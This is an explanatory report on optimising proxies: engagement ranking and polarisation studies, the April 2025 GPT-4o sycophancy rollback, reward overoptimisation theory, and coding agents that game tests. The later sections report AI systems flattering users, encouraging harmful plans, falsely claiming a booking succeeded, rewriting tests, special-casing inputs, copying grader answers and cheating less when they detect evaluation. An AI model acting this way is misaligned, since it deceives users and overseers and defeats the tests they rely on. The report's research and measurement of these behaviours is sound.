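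The researchers also re-sorted each user's roughly 20 tweets by stated preference and kept the top ten. This selection was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. People may enjoy attacks on their opponents even on reflection. However, a platform has far more than 20 tweets to choose from and might find civil ones from the other side that users would welcome.

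### Experiments that changed the feed

An audit shows what a ranking selects, but not whether months of exposure to it change people. During the 2020 US election, academics and Meta staff ran experiments on real feeds. One outcome they measured was affective polarisation, or how much people like their own party and dislike the other. Under the project's terms, Meta could not block publication, and the lead academics had the final say over the analysis.

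Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 Facebook users for three months. They cut the share of posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups to 36% for some users and left it at 54% for the rest. They found no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including affective polarisation. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, switched users to newest-first feeds in a study of about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram (Princeton SPIA, 2023). According to the abstract, these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook but more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and their polarisation did not measurably change either.

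Switching off a ranking may not undo its effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X (formerly Twitter) to a ranked or newest-first feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the newest-first feed, the ranked feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. People who switched from the ranked feed to the newest-first one showed no comparable change. The likely reason is that the ranking leads users to follow conservative activists, whom they keep following after it is switched off. Affective polarisation did not change in either group.

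Other researchers have moved particular kinds of post instead of replacing the whole ranking. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in November 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to re-rank X users' feeds for a week before the 2024 election. A language model identified political posts that expressed at least four of eight hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. The study had 1,256 participants and two experiments, each with its own control group.

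Users who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt about 2.5 degrees colder. Surveys within the feed also found changes in anger and sadness, but these had disappeared by the end of the experiment. The researchers found no significant effect on engagement. They compare the size of the shift in warmth to about three years of growth in American polarisation, but this does not mean that feeds caused that growth.

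*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the re-ranking studies, tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit over six months from September 2024. Two rankings raised posts that a classifier rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned, and one of these also lowered insults and outrage. The other three added news from 95 credible sources, posts that defied party stereotypes, or political posts likely to appeal to both parties.

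On average, the new rankings lowered the polarisation index by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap in warmth between the parties by 1.5 degrees. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 on X. Well-being did not change, and users reported slightly worse experiences. The ranking that added news reduced polarisation the most, by 0.044, but also worsened users' reported experience the most, by 0.068, so users may not prefer a feed that improves relations between parties.

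*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* acknowledges that the effect is small and suggests that the 2020 studies found none because they tested different changes. Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, so their result does not contradict the later effect of 0.027, which is less than a quarter of that size.

### From individual users to society

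The experiments support a narrower criticism of engagement ranking than the popular one. The evidence that such ranking goes against users' stated wishes is strongest for political posts, which Meta says make up about 3% of what Americans see on Facebook. For tweets in general, people slightly preferred the ranked feed. Some re-ranking also reduces engagement little or not at all, so commercial pressure does not fully explain why platforms rank feeds as they do.

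The effect of ranked feeds on society is much harder to determine. A Facebook spokesman, Andy Stone, pointed out that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed, so ranked feeds cannot be their only cause. But the experiments cannot show that the feeds' contribution is small, because each one changed what some Americans saw while their friends, newspapers and politicians carried on as before. Stray and colleagues plausibly expect larger effects if a platform changed its ranking for everybody, because people who want an audience would adapt their posts, but this has not been tested.

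The Polish party's estimate describes this kind of adaptation. It is one team's account of its own behaviour, with no comparison group, and blaming Facebook was convenient for the party. But if the estimate is right, the party's posts became more negative for everyone who saw them, including people with newest-first feeds. Comparing those people with users of the ranked feed would therefore miss that part of the effect.

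## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

Social media ranking software chooses among posts that people have already written, but a chatbot writes its own answers, so training it to please people can change the content of those answers. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Researchers call this sycophancy, which includes agreeing with false claims, giving undeserved praise and slanting advice towards what the user already seems to think.

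### From people's choices to a reward

Developers who train a chatbot on human approval start with a language model that can already answer questions. They show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. From many such choices they train a reward model, which can give any answer a score. They usually fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

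If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Once trained, the reward model can score far more answers than people could read. But it has learned only which answers people chose, and people sometimes choose an answer because it sounds confident or agrees with them.

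The developers then use reinforcement learning to push the chatbot towards high scores. In the standard form, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, set it out, training looks for the chatbot π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

- r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. The average covers many prompts and the answers the chatbot gives to them.
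- π_ref is the model as it was before this stage of training.
- KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the chatbot has drifted from that starting model. It is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the chatbot's answers, so it is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the chatbot gives answers that used to be rare.
- β is the price of drifting. A high β keeps the chatbot close to its starting point.

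The formula includes the penalty because a reward model is most reliable on answers like those it learned from. Suppose the starting model flatters the user in 10% of its answers, and raters like flattery enough for the reward model to give it one extra point. The formula then reaches its maximum when the chatbot flatters in 23% of its answers if β is 1, 45% if β is 0.5 and 86% if β is 0.25. The penalty limits the flattery without removing it, and would limit an equally popular improvement just as much.

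### The update of April 2025

ChatGPT's reward combines several signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists questions such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's published rules for model behaviour) and whether users like it. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These clicks are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But like engagement on social media, they record an immediate reaction. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

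According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' thumbs ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. A change that adds the thumbs ratings with a weight of 0.3 leaves the honest answer ahead, by 0.95 to 0.87. A second change that favours flattery equally would also look harmless if the company tested it alone. With both in place, the flattering answer wins by 1.14 to 1.10. OpenAI gave no actual weights and called its explanation an early assessment, so the thumbs ratings are a likely but unproven cause of the flattery.

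OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it, and the model generally did well on sets of questions about mathematics, coding, personality and other things. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. But this test relied on measures such as thumbs up and thumbs down, the kind of signal the update had just added to training. A model that has learned to win approval should do well on such a test whether or not its answers have improved. OpenAI did not require any test for sycophancy before a release, although its Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy.

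Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone. The company gave more weight to its good figures than to these impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the affair. Besides flattering people, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it removed much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

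In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with answers that people enjoy and later regret, but not with flattery they never recognise.

The changes that OpenAI announced on 2 May were more about how it decides on releases. Behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality could now block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. The company also said it would add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models early and announce even small updates.

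### Training on simulated users

In a comment reproduced in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, responded that including thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understood all the ways it could go wrong. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already found some of those ways in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They had other language models play the users of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. The simulated users rated its answers, the researchers trained it on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, and they repeated the process several times.

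Harmful behaviour appeared after only a few rounds. When users wanted support for a plan to take drugs or steal, the model learned to encourage them. In another setting, it had to book tickets with a tool that failed, and users could not see the failure. They gave bad ratings when told about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

Real users would not all reward such answers, so Williams and colleagues also tested a mix in which only some users were susceptible. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else suitable advice. Training rewards this difference in treatment. If, for example, susceptible users gave +1 for encouragement and −1 for a warning, and everyone else did the opposite, encouraging everybody would earn −0.96 on average and warning everybody would earn +0.96. Only a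 model that treated the two groups differently could earn the full +1.

The model identified susceptible users from background descriptions, many of which implied that the person was gullible or depended on the chatbot. These hints made the task easier, but the result also held without them. Paid raters are harder to exploit this way because a model usually has no information about who will rate it and can use only tricks that work on the average rater.

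Standard tests would have missed the problem. Scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language often stayed the same after training, even when every user was susceptible. With 2% susceptible users, they were no different from the original model's. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, though, the model trained this way tried to talk users out of their trip instead of lying, for instance by mentioning the weather, which is harder to detect.

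The experiments used simulated users, so they cannot show how often real feedback would have such effects. The researchers found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so it was not limited to one small model. The results also suggest that OpenAI's A/B test was a weaker safeguard than it seemed, because the average result across all users can improve while the advice to a small minority becomes dangerous.

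### The overoptimisation law of 2022

Even if no users are susceptible, developers have to decide how far to optimise a chatbot for high scores. To find out when more optimisation starts to do harm, they need to compare the reward model's scores with the real quality of the answers, but having people judge enough answers is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of human judges and treating its scores as the true quality. The large model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, whose scores served as the measure to optimise.

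They then optimised against the smaller models in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n selection, leaves the chatbot unchanged but has it write n answers and keeps the one with the highest measured score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true score followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection, and

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

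The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and this β is unrelated to the penalty for drifting. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so each value of d corresponds to a number of answers, n. The following illustrative table uses α = 1 and β = 0.25 and assumes that the measured score rises as 1.2d.

| d | Answers to choose from | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
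| 1 | about 6 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 147 | 2.4 | 1.00 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 3.6 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 4.8 | 0 |

The true score peaks at 1.0 with about 147 answers. At d = 4 it falls back to zero, the same as taking the first answer.

The measured score keeps rising because an extra candidate replaces the current winner only if it scores higher. At first the new winners tend to be better answers, but later they are increasingly answers that the reward model overrates. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a reward model may keep favouring length well after it stops helping. Someone who watched only the measured score would see steady progress.

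In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the gap in the table has a regressional part, 0.2d, which comes from selecting lucky errors, and an extremal part, 0.25d², which comes from answers unlike those the reward model learned from. Gao and colleagues interpret their own results similarly. They attribute the fall in the true score mainly to extremal failure, because regressional failure alone would only have slowed its rise.

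Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The decline is more gradual with reinforcement learning, but the chatbot also drifts much further for the same improvement, so d can't be used to compare the two methods. Penalising drift had the same effect as stopping the training early and did not raise the true score at any given distance, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

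Larger reward models had a smaller β and so withstood more optimisation. A chatbot with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between measured and true scores was nearly identical. This counts against the idea that more capable systems always widen the gap. However, the comparison covers only two sizes of model from the GPT-3 generation, and Gao and colleagues thought these models too weak to actively manipulate a reward model.

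The method also leaves out any difference between what raters choose and what is good for them, because it defines the large reward model's scores as correct. The law therefore explains little about the failure of April 2025 if it happened because users really approved of flattery.

Some developers now skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the law's formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods.

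The 2022 results did not yield a clear rule for how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one from a simplified model. If people have made M comparisons and the chatbot may drift by a divergence of up to K, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. The sensible limit on drift therefore grows only with the logarithm of M, so each tenfold increase in comparisons raises it by about 2.3.

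Aouad and colleagues checked the rule with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of people. The best true score clearly grew far more slowly than M or its square root. For the smallest reward model, it is hard to tell from the data whether the score grew with the square root of log M or with log M itself, but either way the returns from more data diminish quickly.

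### Why a penalty on drift may not be enough

In the hiring example at the start, very large errors were rare, and a wider search still found better people. The effect of stricter selection depends heavily on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. An error is light-tailed if huge values are practically impossible, as with the normal distribution, and heavy-tailed if they are merely uncommon. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats the measure as the goal plus an independent error. If both are normally distributed, the goal keeps improving as selection gets stricter. If the goal has an upper limit and the error has a heavy tail, the goal improves at first, then falls back to its average.

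An example shows why it gets worse. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality, which runs from 0 to 1, plus an error. An answer needs a score of at least 10 to be chosen, and errors above any given size average 1.5 times that size. Answers of quality 0 need an error of at least 10, so those that pass have an average score of 15. Answers of quality 1 need an error of only 9, so those that pass have an average error of 13.5 and an average score of 14.5. Among the answers that pass, the worse ones therefore tend to score higher.

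Selecting for a measure can backfire even when it correlates strongly with the goal. According to El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule for heavy tails, selecting anything narrower than the top 49% can be counterproductive if the correlation is 0.9. At 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

The KL penalty is supposed to prevent this kind of harm by keeping the chatbot close to the starting model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that it can fail. A chatbot can behave almost exactly as before but very occasionally give an answer with an absurdly high score. In the table below, the chatbot gives such an answer just often enough to raise its average score by 10. The starting model's chance of giving that answer was 1/score² in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−score) in the light-tailed case.

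| Score of the rare answer | New frequency | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

If the errors are heavy-tailed, the chatbot can get its 10 points with almost no drift, whereas light-tailed errors would require it to drift a long way. Even a severe penalty therefore hardly matters in the heavy-tailed case, and the chatbot is no more useful than before because nearly all its answers are unchanged. Kwa and colleagues show that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of real quality, relaxing the penalty can make the chatbot as good as one likes.

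The proof shows that such a chatbot exists, but it doesn't show that training would find it. Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. When they searched for answers that one of the models scored extremely highly, the best they found was so improbable that giving it 1% of the time would have required a divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. They still expect future rewards could have heavy-tailed errors. A cap on the reward would prevent this particular failure.

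Light tails are only partly reassuring, because in practice errors probably depend on the quality of the answer. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. With normal distributions, optimisation still improves the goal, provided the goal varies more than the error. But they also construct a case in which large errors accompany poor quality and optimisation drives the goal to its minimum.

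A slight but steady preference for flattery among raters is enough to make a model flatter its users, even without outlier scores, as in the example where the share of flattering answers rose from 10% to 86%. No choice of β can correct this, because the penalty applies to good and bad changes alike.

### Flattery in the models of 2026

Current models still flatter people. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight widely used models in conversations of five exchanges with a simulated user, who might repeat a request, push back or mention being upset. They used another model to check whether the replies gave way without good reason or offered undeserved praise. Without a special instruction, the models tended to give way as the user kept up the pressure.

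The models probably give in to users less often in everyday use. The researchers designed the conversations to provoke sycophancy, and when they had two versions of a scenario, they kept the one that another model had failed. A model could also fail because of a single misjudged clause.

When the researchers told the models to put accuracy first, the models stuck to the facts but overcorrected, and their replies became cold. If a user is angry with a colleague who missed a deadline and suspects it was deliberate, a good reply acknowledges the frustration and explains that the delay doesn't prove intent. A model told to be accurate is more likely to leave out the acknowledgement. Pulipaka and colleagues scored warmth separately because a cold reply would get full marks on a test of sycophancy alone.

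Better training can also help, although Pulipaka and colleagues write that no training-stage fix is established yet and that even carefully filtered data can produce sycophantic models. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was "markedly improved" on sycophancy compared with Sonnet 4.6. The company also found slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. The prompting experiment showed a similar trade-off.

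Newer models are not always less sycophantic. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared three generations of Google's Gemini and found average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for generation 2.0, 1.83 for 2.5 and 1.48 for 3.0. The increase was small, and generation 3.0 was not statistically different from 2.0. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time.

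Conlon and Schwardmann also studied how sycophantic advice affects people's decisions. Their 1,500 participants said which way they were leaning on choices such as how to invest or how much to give away, and some then consulted a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. Its advice still brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, apparently because people learned something from it and allowed for the slant. Most of the 249 researchers surveyed had expected the advice to push them further apart. The effect weakened when Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more sycophantic. So flattery reduces the value of advice, but slanted advice can still be better than none, at least for decisions like these.

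Participants also found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They were somewhat less willing to use it again, though the evidence for this is weak. If other users react similarly, companies have little to gain from adding more flattery. Users in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like the sycophantic GPT-4o, but that update also changed several other things, so their approval may have had little to do with the flattery.

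## Coding agents that pass the tests without doing the work

Developers can train a model to write code by rewarding it when the code passes automated tests, instead of relying on human approval. Tests are an attractive source of reward because flattery does not affect their results. But code can pass its tests without doing what the user needs, and coding agents, which edit files and run commands, can make this happen in many ways.

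### From a test suite to a reward

A test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For a function that recognises prime numbers, tests might check that it returns "yes" for 7 and "no" for 8. In training, the model receives a task and some files, writes code, and typically gets a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Tests suit this purpose because programmers already write them and a machine can run them millions of times. Unlike a human grader's judgement, the results aren't affected by fatigue or a confident tone.

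The user wants software that works on all inputs, including those nobody thought to test, and that other people can maintain. A test suite checks a small sample of this, and sometimes checks it wrongly. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of a popular set of bug-fixing tasks from real software projects. The audit covered the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of these, about 16% of the whole set, had tests that reject working solutions. On such a task, code fitted to the faulty test can pass while a sound solution fails.

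The simplest reward hack is special-casing, in which the code checks for the test's input and returns the expected answer without computing it. An agent that can reach the test files may delete or rewrite a failing test. It may also redefine what "equal" means so that every comparison succeeds, or end the program with the signal for success before any check has run. Sometimes an agent can find the answer in the project's own files. NIST, the US standards institute, reports that agents working on SWE-bench Verified searched a project's version history for information about its later code.

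Training a model to pass tests can make a rare hack common, especially on hard tasks. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of its attempts and that cheating always passes. After each round, the developer keeps only the attempts that passed and trains the model to use each approach as often as it appears among them. Each round then divides the odds of cheating rather than working honestly by the fraction of honest attempts that pass.

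| Honest attempts that pass | Cheating after 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 56% | 97% |
| 5% | 17% | 99% | over 99.9% |

These figures exaggerate how quickly cheating spreads, because real training moves in smaller steps and honest work also improves with practice. But they do show why task difficulty and the quality of the check both matter. If a better check caught 90% of the cheats, cheating would die out on tasks where honest work succeeds 20% of the time, but still spread on tasks where honest work succeeds only 5% of the time.

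### METR's tests of o3

METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, found many cases of this behaviour in the spring of 2025. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) focuses on OpenAI's o3, though METR saw similar behaviour in other companies' models. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its code instead found the correct answer the scoring program had already calculated and returned it. The code also disabled a step needed to time the work properly, so the program seemed to run almost infinitely fast.

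How often this happened depended heavily on the tasks. An early version of o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks. It hacked in roughly 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of harder problems from AI research, and METR eventually found hacking in every run on one of these problems. The model can read the whole scoring program in RE-Bench tasks, which makes the program easier to bypass and may also give the model the idea. METR could not separate the effect of this access from the effects of task difficulty or the different software around the model.

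These rates are probably too low. METR looked for suspiciously high scores on one set of tasks and had another model flag suspicious runs on the other set, then reviewed the results by hand. When it tried both methods on the same runs of an older Claude model, each missed hacks that the other had found. People who attempted METR's tasks almost never cheated in this way, even though they could earn more money with a higher score. METR knows of one case, although it also caught a few people starting their clocks late, an easier trick that the models could not use.

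Asking o3 not to cheat made little difference. METR added various instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reprints the results.

| Added instruction | Runs with a plan to hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

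The difference between 80% and 70% is only two runs out of 20, so the table cannot show which wording works best, or that any of them works. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a small repeat of the experiment, found hacking in ten runs out of ten. Clearer instructions did not help there either, but an instruction more specific to the situation reduced the number to three.

### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

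Reviewers often struggle to tell a clever solution from a hack. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this problem by using tasks that no agent could pass honestly. They took existing coding tasks and had a model alter the tests to contradict the written instructions. Some versions had one wrong expected value, and others required two different results for the same input. They told the agents to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was faulty. Any agent that passed had therefore broken the rules, so the pass rate measured how often agents cheated.

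GPT-5, the strongest model tested, cheated on 76% of the bug-fixing tasks whose tests contained one wrong value and 54% of those whose tests contradicted each other. On short puzzles with one wrong test value, it cheated on only 2.9%. More capable models generally cheated more, but Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than its older Sonnet 3.7. Claude models mostly rewrote the tests, whereas GPT-5 and o3 also special-cased inputs, redefined equality and wrote functions whose answers changed with the number of times the tests had called them.

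The wording of the instructions mattered much more here than in METR's experiment. On short puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one, which included an instruction to stop if the tests were wrong. o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the strictest prompt. On the larger bug-fixing tasks, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

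Zhong and colleagues then changed what the agents could do. Hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks, because models, like programmers, learn from seeing which tests fail. Making the tests read-only kept most of the benefit of seeing them and stopped agents from rewriting them, but didn't stop special-casing. In the basic set-up, an agent that failed kept receiving reports of failed tests and had to continue. When agents could instead end the task by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

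So part of the high cheating rate came from a set-up that left these agents no acceptable way to finish. Most everyday tasks have an honest solution, so cheating rates on impossible tasks are weak evidence of how often agents cheat on everyday ones.

### Two DeepSeek models with different training

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested thirteen models on tasks that could be solved honestly, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. The prompt did not mention cheating. Thaman scored the correctness of the result separately from how the agent reached it. In one task, o3 had to pick certain entries out of a large log. It found a file of answers belonging to the grading program and copied them, taking two steps instead of the usual eight or so. This counted as an exploit even though the result was correct.

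Some tasks also had a hard version, with more data, tighter limits or extra checks, but the same opportunities to cheat. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploits, standard tasks | Exploits, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
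| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The most interesting comparison is between two models that the Chinese company DeepSeek built from the same base model, which had learned to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero's exploit rate was more than 20 times V3's, and the gap appeared in all four families of tasks. With fewer than 300 scored runs per model, V3's rate amounts to one or two exploits and R1-Zero's to more than 30. The exact ratio is therefore uncertain, but the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

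Thaman does not conclude that reinforcement learning taught R1-Zero to cheat, because the two models differ in all their later training. R1-Zero was never trained on the examples that could have taught V3 to follow instructions properly, and V3's training also included some reinforcement learning. The same gap would appear if the base model already had some tendency to take shortcuts, V3's examples suppressed it, and reinforcement learning merely left it in place. A cleaner experiment would train a single model on such examples, then test it before and after a further stage of reinforcement learning.

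Thaman finds the same pattern at other companies, where the models with more emphasis on reinforcement learning cheated more often. This evidence is weaker. For Anthropic, for example, Thaman compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the later Sonnet 4.5, and the company may have learned how to discourage cheating in between.

The effect of difficulty is easier to interpret because the hard tasks offered no new ways to cheat. No model's exploit rate was lower on these tasks. Rates also jumped when an agent had to carry out five or more linked steps, and the fifth step was the first whose result the agent could not check. Both patterns fit the idea that a shortcut becomes more likely as honest work gets harder or less certain to succeed. The increase for each of the two Claude 4.5 models is too small to establish on its own.

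When Thaman removed the stray answer files, protected the grading program and verified each step, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents still solved 82.8% of the tasks, compared with 83.2% before. Many of the exploits were evidently unnecessary, since the agents could do the work without them.

### Do more capable models cheat more?

Even before coding agents existed, researchers had reason to expect that more capable systems would exploit flawed rewards. In 2022 Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt trained programs of different abilities on deliberately flawed rewards. In one simulation, the program controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The reward was the average speed of traffic, but the real goal was short journeys. Smaller programs merged their cars into the traffic, while programs beyond a certain size parked a car on the slip road, so that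 the motorway flowed freely and everyone behind the parked car was stuck. This raised the measured reward, but performance on the real goal collapsed. Pan and colleagues found several such sudden changes, which worried them because tests on weaker systems would not reveal them in advance.

The evidence from coding agents is less uniform. ImpossibleBench found more cheating in more capable models, except in Claude. Rogero notes that the company Cursor found the same general pattern, except in OpenAI's GPT models. SpecBench, however, found less hacking in more capable models. In Thaman's results, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved nearly the same share of tasks, but on standard tasks Claude's exploit rate was 0% and o3's was 11.8%. Greater capability makes new hacks possible, but how often a model uses them seems to depend heavily on its training.

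### The models of 2026

Some of the rates have fallen. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the following figures for tasks with no honest solution.

| Task and instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no instruction | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, told not to hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer screen, neutral instruction | 24.0% | 13.3% |
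| Using a computer screen, told not to hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, says the model is less likely than earlier ones to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. Monitoring of its use inside the company found that it got round safety filters or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. That figure covers mostly ordinary work and only one kind of misbehaviour, so it is not comparable with rates on impossible tasks.

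Rogero lists several results from 2026 that go the opposite way. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had run on its main software suite, so METR did not regard its scores as a robust measure of its ability. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on a test. Cursor had a model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 and concluded that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution. Whether retrieving a solution is cheating depends on the purpose, since a user with a broken program would welcome an existing fix, while a tester wants to know whether the agent could have written one.

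In November 2026, outside testers ran a set of tasks that tempt models to cheat. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. When the testers added a line to one of the tasks saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate on it fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

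A model that cheats less when told it is being tested may also cheat less when it recognises a test on its own, in which case the 10% understates how much cheating users will see. The tests took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Still, Fable 5.2 exploited a badly designed grader on a different task, and the testers estimate that it lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. In some runs, Fable 5.2 claimed that its solution used slightly different numbers from those in the code. The testers at first mistook this for an error in their own grading.

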